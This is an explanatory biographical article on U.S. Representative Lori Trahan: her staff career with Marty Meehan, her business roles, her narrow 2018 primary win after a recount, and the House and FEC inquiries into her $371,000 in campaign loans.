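# Lori Trahan: from congressional staffer to Massachusetts congresswoman

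## Georgetown, Marty Meehan's office and business, 1991 to 2017

Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has represented the Third Congressional District of Massachusetts in the U.S. House of Representatives since January 3, 2019. The district includes 35 cities and towns in the north of the state, among them Lowell, the old mill city where she grew up. She sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of the country's technology law. Her congressional office's *Biography* also lists her as co-chair of the Democratic Policy and Communications Committee, which works on the party's message in the House, and describes her 2018 race as her first for any public office. Before that race, she had spent ten years on the staff of Marty Meehan, an earlier congressman from Lowell, and twelve years in business. House payroll records and official directories offer a check on her account of her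 years with Meehan, but there is very little to check her account of her business years against.

Trahan, then Lori Loureiro, graduated from Lowell High School in 1991 and went to Georgetown University in Washington on a four-year scholarship to play volleyball in Division I, the top tier of American college sport. She enrolled in the School of Foreign Service and hoped to become a diplomat. In *Hoya Grads in Congress Reflect on Their Journey*, a written interview with Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, she recalled that volleyball left her no time for student government, study abroad or internships. She said in Roll Call's *Lori Trahan got the band back together* (2019) that she had applied for an internship in Congress but gave up the idea because practice took four or five hours a day.

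Trahan's Georgetown degree is a Bachelor of Science, although published profiles disagree. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Congressional Directory for the 116th Congress* (2020) lists a "B.S., regional and comparative studies", dated 1995, and the Biographical Directory of Congress, reprinted in Voteview's *Lori Trahan*, also gives a B.S. Georgetown University's *28 Georgetown Alumni and Faculty Sworn Into 119th U.S. Congress* (2025) lists her as "SFS'95", which confirms that she attended the School of Foreign Service, whose undergraduate degree is a B.S. The Catt Center's *Lori Trahan*, a profile from an Iowa State University archive of women's political speeches, instead gives a Bachelor of Arts. This probably began as a guess, because the profile's wording is nearly identical to that of a short biography from Trahan's congressional office, which mentions a "Bachelor's" in comparative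 and regional studies without "of Arts" or any other type.

### Ten years with Marty Meehan

Meehan, a former prosecutor from Lowell, had won his House seat in 1992. After graduation Trahan went home and spent the summer working one floor away from his district staff. She got to know them, and when his Washington office needed a scheduler, she took the job.

A scheduler keeps the member's calendar of hearings, votes, meetings and travel, and handles the many requests for the member's time. Trahan told Roll Call that the job is entry-level but puts the scheduler in contact with everyone in the office. The chief of staff is the top aide, who hires and supervises the others, manages the member's House budget, and advises the member on politics and legislation. Meehan's chief of staff oversaw offices in Washington, Lowell, Lawrence and Haverhill.

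Her biographies say she worked her way up from scheduler to chief of staff but give no date. Records place the promotion between mid-2001 and July 2005. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Congressional Directory for the 106th Congress* (2000), published that February, lists Bill McCann as Meehan's senior aide, under the older title of administrative assistant. Trahan does not appear, but the entry has room for only two staff members. House payroll data for April to June 2001, reproduced in LegiStorm's *Former Rep. Marty Meehan (D-Massachusetts, 5th)*, list her as "Scheduler", with McCann still in the top post and other people as legislative director and policy director. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Congressional Directory for the 109th Congress* (2005), published that July, names "Lori Loureiro" as chief of staff. By the spring of 2006, LegiStorm's listing has Robert Letteney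 in the job and does not include Trahan.

So the promotion came after June 2001 and no later than July 2005, and she was still a scheduler, at least in title, after about six years. The pay hints that the title undersold her a little. She earned $10,500 for that quarter of 2001, exactly what one of Meehan's legislative assistants earned and more than any of his staff assistants, though well short of McCann's $17,500. (LegiStorm warns against turning quarterly sums into salaries, since bonuses can distort them.)

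Vote Smart, a non-profit that compiles candidates' biographies, lists her as Meehan's chief of staff for the whole of 1995 to 2005, which the payroll rules out. It also lists her as deputy treasurer of Massachusetts from 2002 to 2004. That job would fit into the gap between the two dated records, but it is hard to believe. The Biographical Directory and the 2020 Congressional Directory both give unbroken service with Meehan, and her own campaign biography omits the treasurer's office, which a candidate would have good reason to mention.

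Some evidence of what Trahan did as a manager comes from *Three Campaigned for Rep. Lori Trahan as Students, Graduated into Jobs*, for which Webster (2019) interviewed two former Meehan aides, Emily Byrne and Sara Khun-Leng, whom Trahan had helped to hire and then mentored. Both had reason to speak well of her, since they were on her congressional staff by then and the publisher, the University of Massachusetts Lowell, was part of a university system of which Meehan was president. The article also dates their hiring to Trahan's time as chief of staff, which cannot be right for Khun-Leng, who was already on the payroll in the spring of 2001. Still, several colleagues from those years came back to work for Trahan when she set up her own office in 2019, which people don't usually do for a boss they disliked.

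Much of the office's work was local. A biography from Marty Meehan's congressional office focuses on federal grants for Lowell, a job training center at the closed Fort Devens army base, and help for workers who lost their jobs after the Malden Mills fire. The office's national achievement was the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002. The bill was known as McCain-Feingold in the Senate, after John McCain and Russ Feingold, and as Shays-Meehan in the House, after Meehan and his Republican partner, Christopher Shays of Connecticut. The House leadership opposed it, but supporters forced a vote with a discharge petition, which requires signatures from 218 members, a majority of the House. The House passed the bill in February, and President George W. Bush signed it in March.

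The Act's main target was "soft money", the unlimited sums that corporations, unions and wealthy donors could give the national parties as long as the money nominally went to general party activity and not to electing a particular federal candidate. The Act banned the national parties from accepting it. The Act also barred corporations and unions from using their own treasuries to pay for broadcast advertisements that named a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. The Supreme Court struck down the advertising ban in *Citizens United* in 2010.

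In return, candidates could raise more regulated money. Since the 1970s, an individual could give a federal candidate at most $1,000 per election. The Act doubled the limit to $2,000 and adjusted it for inflation every two years. By the 2018 campaign it was $2,700, and because primary and general elections count separately, one donor could give the same candidate $5,400. Loans from other people count toward the limit, but the candidate's own money does not. The Act also wrote a definition of a candidate's "personal funds" into the statute, which mattered to Trahan later, when her 2018 campaign loans came under inquiry.

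Trahan has credited this law to Meehan's office as a whole, telling Roll Call that "we were successful as an office". The records confirm that she was on his staff, but they don't show her drafting the bill or negotiating over it. Nine months before it passed the House, she was still the scheduler, while Glen Shor ran the legislative staff and Amy Rosenbaum ran policy. She may have moved up by early 2002, and even a scheduler in a small office would have seen much of the fight over the bill. Campaign literature or a newspaper endorsement that credits her with a larger role is weak evidence, since neither is a record of who did what.

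She left in 2005 because, she told Roll Call, partisanship had become the norm. She had lived through the 1995 government shutdown and the Republican attempt to remove President Clinton, and by the time she left, she felt that big bipartisan laws like the 2002 Act belonged to the past.

### ChoiceStream and Concire

She next worked for ChoiceStream, a technology company in Kendall Square, a start-up hub in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Catt Center describes it as a marketing software company. Its early product recommended items to visitors on retail and media websites, and it later moved into targeted online advertising. Both businesses depend on data about what people look at and buy.

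Vote Smart lists Trahan as vice president for marketing and account management from 2005 to 2011 and chief revenue officer in 2011. A chief revenue officer is the executive responsible for a company's revenue, usually through sales, marketing and relations with existing customers. Her campaign biography on the fundraising site CrowdBlue mentions only this more senior title, and says that in the role she oversaw commercial activities for the company's main lines of business and helped widen its range of services. This could give the impression that she held the post for six years. If Vote Smart is right, she held it for a year at most. However, Vote Smart's dates may not be reliable, because the same profile lists her as chief of staff at 21.

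She has often described herself as the only female executive at the company. The claim appears in her interviews, campaign material and office biographies, but no company document or outside report supports it. It is plausible for a start-up of the period and may well be true. The accounts of her results there come from the same sources and also lack outside support. They give no figures for sales, customers or the size of her team.

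After ChoiceStream, Trahan co-founded the Concire Leadership Institute, known as Concire, a small consulting firm owned by women, and was its chief executive. Vote Smart dates her time in charge from 2012, which is the best available evidence for when the firm began. Trahan told Roll Call that she started the company "with two other women from Harvard Business School", but she attended the school in 2013, a year after the firm's apparent start. Perhaps only her partners had the Harvard connection at first, or perhaps 2012 is a year early. She took the Advanced Management Program, a course for senior executives that does not lead to a degree, so the official directories say "attended".

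Descriptions of Concire's services are broad. The CrowdBlue biography describes the firm as working with executive teams "across industries" to improve things for their customers and employees. A biography from Lori Trahan's congressional office, dating from her first term, adds advice on business strategy and on the conditions that let employees, especially women, do well. Lori Trahan for Congress' *Lowell Native Lori Trahan Announces Candidacy for Tsongas Congressional Seat* (2017) emphasizes customer service and diversity and inclusion. These descriptions are compatible, but none names a client or gives the firm's revenue or headcount.

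The closest thing to outside confirmation is a September 2017 story in the local newspaper, the Lowell Sun, *Westford's Trahan eyes 3rd District U.S. rep seat*, which introduces her as "a consulting firm CEO". The story is independent reporting, but it confirms only her job title. The lack of other evidence is not suspicious, because small private partnerships have no duty to publish anything. Still, the only evidence so far for her success in business, which she offered voters as a qualification, is her own account. Concire later came up in a complaint about her campaign's finances.

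### The Lowell seat

In 2007, while Trahan was at ChoiceStream, Meehan resigned from Congress to become chancellor of the University of Massachusetts Lowell. Niki Tsongas, also a Democrat, won the special election to fill the vacancy left by his resignation (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2018) and held the seat until she retired in January 2019. Trahan's campaign later credited Tsongas with ending a 25-year period in which Massachusetts had sent no woman to Congress.

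Tsongas succeeded Meehan, and Trahan succeeded Tsongas, but the district's number changed. Meehan represented the Fifth District. Massachusetts lost one of its ten House seats after the 2010 census and redrew its map, and from January 2013 Tsongas represented the Third. The old Third was a district around Worcester whose congressman, Jim McGovern, now represents the Second. A list of Third District representatives therefore has McGovern before Tsongas, although he never represented Lowell. Today's Fifth District, represented by Katherine Clark, runs through the suburbs nearer Boston.

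The district itself changed much less. Of the 29 communities in Meehan's district in the 2005 directory, 24 are wholly or partly in Trahan's now. Andover, Maynard, Sudbury, Tewksbury and Wayland are no longer included, and the district now extends west to places like Fitchburg and Gardner. The official directories list the same Washington telephone number, 225-3411, for Meehan, Tsongas and Trahan.

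It is also a Democratic seat. The party has held it since Paul Tsongas, Niki's late husband, took it from a Republican in 1974. The Cook Partisan Voting Index rates it D+11, meaning it votes about 11 points more Democratic than the nation in presidential elections. Hillary Clinton carried the area by 57 percent to 35 in 2016. But Republicans have won here in statewide races. Voters preferred Scott Brown to Elizabeth Warren for the Senate in 2012, by 51 percent to 49, and gave Charlie Baker, a moderate Republican governor, 71 percent in 2018. Both men were well known across the state and had a following among independents. Republican House candidates here seldom have either advantage.

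For an ambitious Democrat, then, the deciding contest is usually the party's primary. Meehan reached Congress by beating a sitting Democratic congressman, Chester Atkins, in the 1992 primary. Massachusetts has no runoff, so the candidate with the most votes in the primary becomes the nominee, even with far less than half the vote. An open seat under that rule tends to attract many candidates. After Tsongas announced in the summer of 2017 that she would not run again, Trahan was, by the Lowell Sun's count, the fifth person to show serious interest.

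## The 2018 primary, recount and general election

Tsongas, then 71, announced on August 9, 2017, that she would leave Congress at the end of her term, according to WBUR's *U.S. Rep. Tsongas Will Not Seek Re-Election* (2017). Trahan opened an online fundraiser on September 13. On a Sunday, probably September 17, she filed a statement of organization, the form that registers a campaign committee with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). By then she had raised a little over $10,000, the Lowell Sun reported.

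Trahan, who had never run for office, made her candidacy official on Thursday, October 12, and said she had raised $242,000 in the last two weeks of September. She told the Boston Globe that most of the donations came from women and from inside the district, in a story her campaign excerpted as *Ex-Meehan Aide launches Third District bid*. A later release from the Lori Trahan Campaign (2017) put the total at $241,953 and the women's share at 52 percent. It also introduced her consultants, including Katherine Clark's polling firm and the media firm behind Maura Healey's 2014 campaign for state attorney general.

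### Ten candidates

Ten Democrats made the primary ballot. John Cluverius, a pollster at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, thought so many ran because they saw no obvious front-runner and no agreement among donors or party leaders on who it should be. His comment appears in Roll Call's *Massachusetts Democrats Strain to Stand Out in Rare Open-Seat Race* (2018), which also gives most of the fundraising totals below. The totals run through August 15, the last reporting date before the primary.

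Daniel Koh, 33, had the most money, more than $3 million. He had two Harvard degrees and had been chief of staff to Martin Walsh, the mayor of Boston. Though he had made his career outside the area, he could claim local roots too. He lived in Andover, and his family had settled in Lawrence after emigrating from Korea and Lebanon.

Rufus Gifford, 44, of Concord, raised $2.2 million. He was a longtime Democratic fundraiser who had served as President Obama's ambassador to Denmark, where a television documentary followed his life as a gay diplomat. Two national groups that support gay candidates, the LGBTQ Victory Fund and Equality PAC, endorsed him. ProPublica's *Massachusetts's 3rd District House Race* lists almost $159,000 in their spending during the primary.

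Barbara L'Italien, a state senator, raised just under $800,000. She ran on her record in the legislature and claimed the support of the state's teachers, nurses and firefighters. In July she drew national attention when Fox News booked her by mistake and she used the airtime to criticize President Trump. Juana Matias, a state representative, came from the Dominican Republic as a child and went to school in Haverhill. Her backers included the Congressional Black Caucus PAC and BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus.

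Trahan had raised $1.2 million, much less than Koh or Gifford. But the Portuguese American Journal reported her campaign's claim that she had raised over $530,000 inside the district, more than all her opponents combined.

The other five were Alexandra Chandler, a former intelligence analyst and the first openly transgender person to run for Congress in Massachusetts; Beej Das, a hotel executive; Jeffrey Ballinger, a labor activist; Leonard Golder, a lawyer; and Bopha Malone, a former bank executive who came from Cambodia as a refugee.

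### What Trahan ran on

The candidates agreed on much of their policy, so they relied heavily on biography to set themselves apart. For WBUR's *What The 10 Democrats In The 3rd District Say Differentiates Them* (2018), each candidate answered the same written questions. Trahan cited her working-class childhood in Lowell, her years with Meehan and her time in business. Her top issue was the cost of living. She wanted cheaper health care and prescription drugs, more job training, more money for public schools and college grants, and investment in infrastructure and green technology.

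She also contrasted herself with several rivals who had moved to the district to run. "Some people are moving into this district because they see a political opportunity," she said in an interview excerpted in her campaign's *Westford's Trahan says she was called to run for 3rd District seat*. But she exaggerated when she told WBUR that she had lived in the district her "entire life," since she had spent four years at Georgetown and then worked in Meehan's Washington office.

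Trahan took positions slightly to the right of the party's activists. She called herself a "pragmatic progressive" in her interview with the Globe's editorial board, quoted in Boston.com's *Here's how some Mass. newspapers are endorsing candidates in key races* (2018). She would not promise to abolish Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, but spoke of "radically transforming" it. She did not pledge to pass single-payer health care, in which the government insures everyone, and talked about lowering costs instead. She also declined to call for Trump's impeachment.

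L'Italien, by contrast, had co-sponsored state single-payer bills for more than a decade. Koh promised to fight for universal health care and "never compromise on our values" in the face of Trump's agenda. Trahan told WBUR that Congress worked best when "sensible Republicans work with sensible Democrats". She said she had left Washington in 2005 because such cooperation was lacking.

Caution about ICE carried little risk with these voters. In *Survey of Massachusetts 3rd Congressional District Likely Democratic Primary Voters*, a poll for UMass Lowell and the Globe, Dyck and Cluverius (2018) found that 71 percent wanted to reform the agency and only 9 percent wanted to abolish it. Her emphasis on local roots was less certain to help her. When asked which of four qualities mattered most in a nominee, 51 percent chose standing up to Trump and 15 percent chose having lived in the district most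 of one's life. Long residence mattered more to voters without a college education. Half of those with a high school education or less called it very important, compared with 22 percent of those with a postgraduate degree.

### Polls and endorsements

UMass Lowell's *Gifford leads but majority undecided in 3rd Congressional District Democratic primary* reported that 59 percent of likely voters were undecided in the university's first poll, in April. Gifford led with 11 percent, and Trahan had 5 percent. The second poll surveyed 553 likely voters between August 14 and 21 and had a margin of error of 5.2 points. Koh had risen from 4 percent to 19, while Gifford and L'Italien had 13 percent each, Trahan 8 and Matias 6. About a third of these voters had never heard of Trahan, twice the share who had never heard of Koh.

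Two weeks later Trahan won with nearly 22 percent. Matias also more than doubled his share, while Koh, Gifford and L'Italien each gained only two or three points. If the poll was roughly right, most of the 29 percent who had not named a candidate must have gone to Trahan and Matias.

The Boston Globe and the more conservative Boston Herald endorsed Trahan after the interviews ended. Lori Trahan Campaign's *The Boston Globe Endorses Lori Trahan for Congress in Third District* also lists endorsements from two local papers, the Lowell Sun and the Fitchburg Sentinel & Enterprise. She bought a late burst of television advertising, and her loans to pay for it later led to official inquiries. She also escaped the attacks made on the leading candidates. L'Italien criticized Koh over a lawsuit by a former city employee, who objected to his handling of her sexual harassment complaint. Koh's campaign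 replied that the mayor's office had investigated and fired the supervisor. An anonymous video portrayed Gifford as an out-of-touch outsider. It is hard to say how much each of these helped Trahan.

She had built her local support much earlier. The Lori Trahan Campaign (2018) announced that by March 2018 she had six labor endorsements, including those of the Teamsters, the firefighters of Lowell, Chelmsford and Westford, and the Iron Workers, who represent her father's trade. Three Democratic state representatives from Lowell, Tom Golden, David Nangle and Rady Mom, endorsed her outside the diner where she had waited tables in high school (Lori Trahan Campaign, *'Lowell is for Lori'*).

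Meehan appears in lists of her endorsers, but there is little evidence that he did more for the campaign than that. His name was useful in any case, because news stories routinely introduced her as his former chief of staff. (The August poll came from a campus of the university system he ran, and it put his old aide fourth.)

### The September 4 result

The table gives the final count after the recount, from the Massachusetts Secretary of State's *2018 U.S. House Democratic Primary*. The shares leave out 3,154 blank ballots. The last column shows how many of the 37 cities and towns each candidate won.

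| Candidate | Votes | Share | Communities won |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lori Trahan | 18,580 | 21.7% | 12 |
| Daniel Koh | 18,435 | 21.5% | 13 |
| Barbara L'Italien | 13,018 | 15.2% | 0 |
| Juana Matias | 12,993 | 15.2% | 1 |
| Rufus Gifford | 12,873 | 15.0% | 9 |
| Alexandra Chandler | 4,846 | 5.7% | 2 |
| Beej Das | 1,492 | 1.7% | 0 |
| Jeffrey Ballinger | 1,381 | 1.6% | 0 |
| Bopha Malone | 1,365 | 1.6% | 0 |
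| Leonard Golder | 584 | 0.7% | 0 |
| Others | 102 | 0.1% | 0 |

The top five candidates took 88.6 percent of the vote, and fewer than seven points separated first place from fifth. Because the vote was split so evenly, Trahan won with a little over a fifth of it. There was no runoff between Trahan and Koh, so it is unknown which of them supporters of the other candidates would have preferred.

Trahan won because her support was concentrated in and around Lowell. In Lowell she received 3,981 votes to Koh's 1,029. More than half her total, 9,743 votes, came from five neighboring communities: Lowell, Chelmsford, Dracut, Tyngsborough, and Westford, where she lived. She took 41 percent of the vote in those five and led Koh by 6,293 votes. In the other 32 communities she took 14 percent and trailed him by 6,148, so she won by 145 votes overall.

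This pattern suggests that local ties helped her more than the big Boston newspapers, whose readers live all over the district. The advertising is harder to rule out as an explanation, since it may have worked best on people who already vaguely recognized her name.

Koh had the opposite profile. He won Andover, Haverhill and Methuen, in the east of the district, as well as Gardner and Marlborough, far from his home. But in Lawrence, where his family first lived in America, he won 871 votes to Matias's 6,928, which were more than half of her district total. L'Italien came third without winning any city or town.

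### The recount

Three different margins appear in accounts of this primary, because there were three counts.

| Count | Trahan | Koh | Trahan's lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Associated Press, all precincts reporting | 18,368 | 18,316 | 52 |
| State-certified count, September 10 | 18,527 | 18,405 | 122 |
| Hand recount, September 17 | 18,580 | 18,435 | 145 |

Roll Call's *Massachusetts Primary for Tsongas Seat Too Close to Call* (2018), published the morning after the vote, gave the first pair of figures. Trahan had already declared victory. Koh's campaign wanted a recount, which required 500 certified signatures from Democrats registered in the district. The campaign had turned in 1,300 by September 7, according to WGBH's *Rolling Towards A Recount For The 3rd Congressional Race* (2018).

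On September 10, Secretary of State William Galvin certified the 122-vote margin and ordered the recount. He could order one for the whole district because the margin was under half of one percent, the Associated Press (2018) explained. He also took control of elections in Lowell and Lawrence through November. Lawrence was about to lose its only experienced elections specialist, and Lowell had made several administrative errors, according to WGBH's *Secretary Of State Galvin Takes Control Of Elections In Lawrence And Lowell* (2018). Galvin's Republican opponent that fall, Anthony Amore, questioned whether Galvin was a credible person to oversee the work.

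Local officials then had to examine every ballot in the race by hand between Thursday, September 13, and Monday, September 17. A hand count can find votes that a machine missed, because an optical scanner may read a faint or misplaced mark as a blank when a person can often tell what the voter meant. On the first day, gas explosions and fires struck the Lawrence area, killing a teenager and forcing a mass evacuation. The stored ballots were safe, but officials had to move Lawrence's count to another school building because of power cuts.

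Boston.com followed the recount in *An updating list of the town-by-town results in the 3rd District primary* (2018). Most changes were tiny. Trahan gained one vote each in Berlin and Methuen, and three in Pepperell, where Koh gained one. Koh did best in Andover, his home town, where he gained three votes and Trahan lost two. With 24 of the 37 communities finished, her lead had grown by only five votes, to 127. The rest of her gain came from the remaining 13, which included Lowell.

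The recount added 53 votes for Trahan and 30 for Koh. Blanks fell by 73, from 3,227 to 3,154, and Galvin said he was "delighted that so many blanks became votes", the State House News Service reported. Lowell still had 1,183 blanks in the final count, about a tenth of its ballots, compared with under 3 percent in the rest of the district. Some of those Lowell voters presumably skipped the race on purpose.

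Koh conceded on the Monday, hours before a 5 p.m. deadline. Trahan's lead was 139 votes at that point, according to Roll Call's *Lori Trahan Wins Democratic Primary in Massachusetts' 3rd District* (2018), and reached 145 when the last results came in. That replaced the earlier official margin of 122 as the official result. Reference works that still give the totals as 18,527 to 18,405 are using the count from before the recount.

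### The general election

Koh asked his supporters to unite behind Trahan, and the party held a joint event the next day. L'Italien hosted, and eight of Trahan's nine defeated rivals took part. Matias could not attend, according to the Trahan campaign's *Party Unites Around Lori Trahan as the Democratic Nominee for Congress*.

Her Republican opponent, Rick Green, was a businessman who had run unopposed in his primary. Mike Mullen ran as an independent. Before the recount, Trahan described Green as a Republican "with deep pockets and strong ties to Trump" in her campaign's *Trahan wins Democratic primary for MA3 by 122 votes* (2018). According to ProPublica, Green's campaign raised $986,102 over the whole election cycle and Trahan's raised $2,642,929, though she had needed much of that to win the primary. Mullen raised under $20,000.

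Trahan kept to the economic themes of the primary. Joe Kennedy III, a congressman from a neighboring part of the state, endorsed her at a rally in Lowell on October 18, where she promised to work with him on universal health care, jobs with benefits and public education, according to Lori Trahan Campaign's *Congressman Joe Kennedy endorses Lori Trahan for Congress* (2018). The phrase "universal health care" was bolder than the language she had used with the Globe that summer, but it did not commit her to single-payer, which is only one way to cover everyone. State Senator Jamie Eldridge, who also endorsed her, stressed income inequality, transportation and clean energy.

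Trahan refused donations from corporate political action committees, the funds companies use to collect and pass on employees' contributions. That won her the support of End Citizens United, a group that campaigns against big money's influence in politics. Her pledge still allowed her to accept money from labor unions' committees and to lend her own money to her campaign.

On November 6 Trahan won with 173,175 votes, or 62.0 percent. Green had 93,445 votes (33.5 percent) and Mullen 12,572 (4.5 percent), according to the Massachusetts Secretary of State's *2018 U.S. House General Election*. Green carried five towns (Ashby, Pepperell, Townsend, Westminster and Winchendon), none by more than 305 votes. Trahan had come first in the Democratic primary in Pepperell and Townsend. In Lawrence, where only 231 Democrats had voted for her in September, she received 11,398 votes, 77 percent of the total.

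## The campaign loans and the inquiries into them

Trahan lent her 2018 campaign $371,000 in four loans, all of which the campaign first reported as her own money. But $300,000 of it was originally income of her husband, David Trahan, a home builder, who could legally give her only $2,700 per election. From 2019 to 2023, two House bodies and the Federal Election Commission examined whether that money had become hers before it reached the campaign. They disagreed, but no one penalized her.

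| Date reported | Amount | Origin of the money | Date the campaign banked it |
|---|---:|---|---|
| March 31, 2018 | $50,000 | Husband's income, through a joint account | April 9 |
| June 30, 2018 | $50,000 | Husband's income, through a joint account | July 10 |
| August 23, 2018 | $200,000 | Husband's income, through a joint account | August 22 |
| September 4, 2018 (primary day) | $71,000 | Line of credit on the couple's house | October 2 |

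### The late advertising

Trahan spent $481,000 on television advertising in the last month of the primary, far more than in earlier months, according to MassLive's *Rep. Lori Trahan questioned about $371,000 in campaign funds*. WGBH investigations editor Paul Singer said in *Explaining the Ethics Investigation Into Mass. Rep. Lori Trahan* (2019) that she bought $300,000 of that advertising the day after taking the loan money. He must have meant the August loan, which would have covered two-thirds of that purchase.

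MassLive's headline said the whole $371,000 was spent in the final days, which cannot be right. The campaign had deposited the first $100,000 by July 10, and it deposited the last $71,000 four weeks after the primary. That last loan may have helped pay bills left over from the primary.

Singer thought the advertising "could be a significant factor" in the result. Adav Noti of the Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan group that had filed a complaint against Trahan, told the Lowell Sun that the money "may have made the difference", a remark reprinted in The Blaze's *The House Ethics Committee is looking into a freshman Dem under scrutiny*. Neither had evidence beyond the timing and the 145-vote margin. The timing does fit their view, since the poll that put Trahan at 8 percent ended the day before she wrote the $200,000 check, and she finished with nearly 22 percent.

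Nearly half a million dollars of television advertising probably moved at least 145 votes. But her newspaper endorsements or union support could have done so too, and no survey or study separates these effects.

### The personal funds rule

The $2,700 limit, which the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act ties to inflation, also applies to a candidate's relatives. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted that large gifts from close family carry less risk of corruption, but it let Congress limit them anyway. In September 2017, David Trahan had given the maximum for both the primary and the general election, so if the $300,000 was his, all of it was over the limit, even though the campaign had to repay it.

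A candidate's "personal funds" have three parts under the law:

1. Assets that the candidate had a "legal right of access to or control over" under state law when she became a candidate. She must also have had legal title to them or an equitable interest, meaning a claim on property that is in someone else's name.
2. The candidate's own income during the election cycle, including salary, investment returns and personal gifts of a kind she customarily received before it.
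3. Her share of anything she owns jointly with her spouse. If the ownership document gives no shares, the law presumes half.

The second part does not include a spouse's income, so Trahan's husband's earnings had to qualify under the first or the third. The first part applies as of the day she became a candidate, September 21, 2017.

On June 30, 2018, the last day of the quarter, Trahan lent her campaign $50,000 with a check from her joint account with her husband, which then held $625.59. On July 9 her husband wrote himself a $55,000 check from a company he alone owned and deposited it in the joint account. The campaign deposited her check the next day, the last of the ten days that FEC rules allow. Its quarterly report, filed on July 15, listed the loan as received on June 30 and as coming from her personal funds.

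The March loan followed the same pattern, but the balance was even lower. In August, by contrast, her husband moved the $200,000 into the joint account the day before she wrote the check. The account could not have covered any of the three loans without his deposits.

### From the Globe's story to the House referral

The Boston Globe questioned the loans on March 3, 2019, two months after Trahan took office. Her House financial disclosures showed two joint bank accounts with at most $265,000 between them. Adding the $71,000 home loan still left $35,000 unexplained. The Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* quotes the story, in which Trahan's spokeswoman said the money came from joint accounts, the home loan and "additional income" from Trahan's consulting firm, but would not say whether any came from Trahan's husband. Noti, who had reviewed the filings for the Globe, said the discrepancies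 seemed "unlikely to have an innocent explanation", according to an excerpt in the Campaign Legal Center's *Questions raised about source of late funds*.

The Campaign Legal Center and Gene Blake each filed a complaint with the FEC that month. The Center argued that the reported loans exceeded Trahan's known assets and that voters had a right to know who had paid for her campaign. Blake alleged that she had used her consulting firm, Concire, "to channel illegal contributions into her campaign".

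Bank records contradict Blake's theory, tracing the money from David Trahan's accounts to the joint account and then to the campaign. The commissioners later voted 6 to 0 to reject the allegation against Concire, and the Federal Election Commission (2023) cited those records in explaining the decision. Trahan disclosed earning $274,535 from the firm in 2018. Lending those earnings to the campaign would have raised none of these problems, and investigators never learned why she hadn't done so.

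A third complaint, from the Foundation for Accountability and Civic Trust, went to the Office of Congressional Ethics (OCE), the non-partisan House office that screened complaints and referred them to the House Ethics Committee. Trahan's spokesman, Mark McDevitt, called the complaint behind the OCE's referral meritless and the work of "a right-wing group with a long history of attacking Democrats", according to Roll Call's *Ethics office report says Trahan may have concealed loans by husband*. His reply did not address the Campaign Legal Center, which had raised the same concerns.

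The OCE opened its review in May 2019 and obtained records from the couple's banks. The Trahans refused to cooperate. Lori Trahan's lawyers argued that the office had no authority over what she did before she entered Congress. Singer, who had covered congressional ethics for most of a decade, agreed that the office had usually stayed out of such cases. He speculated that it had stepped in because the FEC had too few commissioners to act.

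In September 2019, the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics adopted *Report Review No. 19-5449*, in which it found "substantial reason to believe" that the campaign had accepted contributions over the limit. Five members voted in favor, none against, and one abstained. The board reasoned that moving David Trahan's money through a joint account had not made it his wife's. It also wrote that Lori Trahan and her campaign "may have intentionally misreported" the dates of the first two loans. In its referral, the board recommended further review and stated that it was not deciding whether anyone had broken the law.

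Trahan gave her own account in a Medium post on October 30, 2019, before the referral became public. She confirmed that the $300,000 came from her husband's income. She wrote that each spouse's earnings belonged to both under a prenuptial agreement, and that "we didn't distinguish". She conceded that her method was "a gray area in campaign finance law" and that she could have done it differently.

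Noti called this "a complete admission of guilt" in a response excerpted in the Campaign Legal Center's *Rep. Lori Trahan Says $300,000 of Campaign Funds Came From Husband*. He argued that the couple had moved the money into the joint account specifically to finance the campaign. By then Trahan had paid or owed her law firm more than $186,000 over her campaign disclosures, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Trahan changes tune on campaign cash*.

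Trahan wrote in her post that her husband made the first two deposits "before I filed my first and second quarterly reports". He made each deposit about a week before she filed the report, but her sentence left out that both came after the dates on which the campaign said it had received the loans.

### What the prenuptial agreement settled

The House Ethics Committee, which has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, voted unanimously to dismiss the matter on July 15, 2020. In November 2019, Trahan's lawyers had given the committee the couple's prenuptial agreement, which the OCE never saw. The agreement made "all wages, salary, and income" during the marriage marital property and gave each spouse equal rights to manage and dispose of it. Such contracts are enforceable in Massachusetts, and the couple signed theirs about ten years before she ran.

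*In the Matter of Allegations Relating to Representative Lori Trahan* (2020), the House Ethics Committee's report, concluded from this that she had a right to her husband's income whichever account it was in, so the loans came from her personal funds. Because the agreement was enough to decide the case, the committee did not rule on whether money in a joint account always belongs to the candidate, a point on which it found the FEC inconsistent.

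The June loan was again a problem, because the company behind the $55,000 deposit already existed at the time of the agreement but was not on its list of assets that would stay separate. The couple had declared that list a full disclosure of what each owned. Trahan, whose statements to the committee were subject to the penalty for perjury, said that the company usually held little besides cash and that the couple had always meant its income to be marital property. The committee noted that she gave no documents to support this, but it found nothing to contradict her and accepted the explanation.

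Trahan said the committee had confirmed "what I've always maintained" and called the accusations "just politics", GBH reported.

The Federal Election Commission was not bound by the committee's decision, and its general counsel's office reached the opposite conclusion in its *First General Counsel's Report* of November 17, 2022. The lawyers accepted that the prenuptial agreement probably gave Trahan an equitable interest in her husband's income, but they doubted that it gave her access to the money or control over it. His accounts were in his name alone, she had reported them to the House as his, and he had to write checks to himself to get the money out. Without his help, they argued, she could have reached it only by going to court.

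The lawyers also relied on timing. Trahan had no access to her husband's 2018 income when she became a candidate in 2017. When Congress wrote family limits into the law in 1974, its negotiators addressed this situation, saying that a relative could not later "grant access or control to the candidate" if the money was meant for the campaign.

Earlier FEC cases offered some support to both sides. Trahan's lawyers cited Tom Hayden, whose 1970s Senate campaign used money from his wife, the actress Jane Fonda, without penalty. The general counsel's office replied that California's community property law had given Hayden control of that money, and that the FEC had warned at the time that the result would likely differ in states without such a law. Massachusetts has no such law. The case closest to Trahan's involved Jim Huffman, a Senate candidate whose wife moved money from her own account to a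 joint one. The FEC treated the transfer as an excessive contribution, and his campaign paid a penalty. But the commissioners deadlocked in two later cases involving joint accounts.

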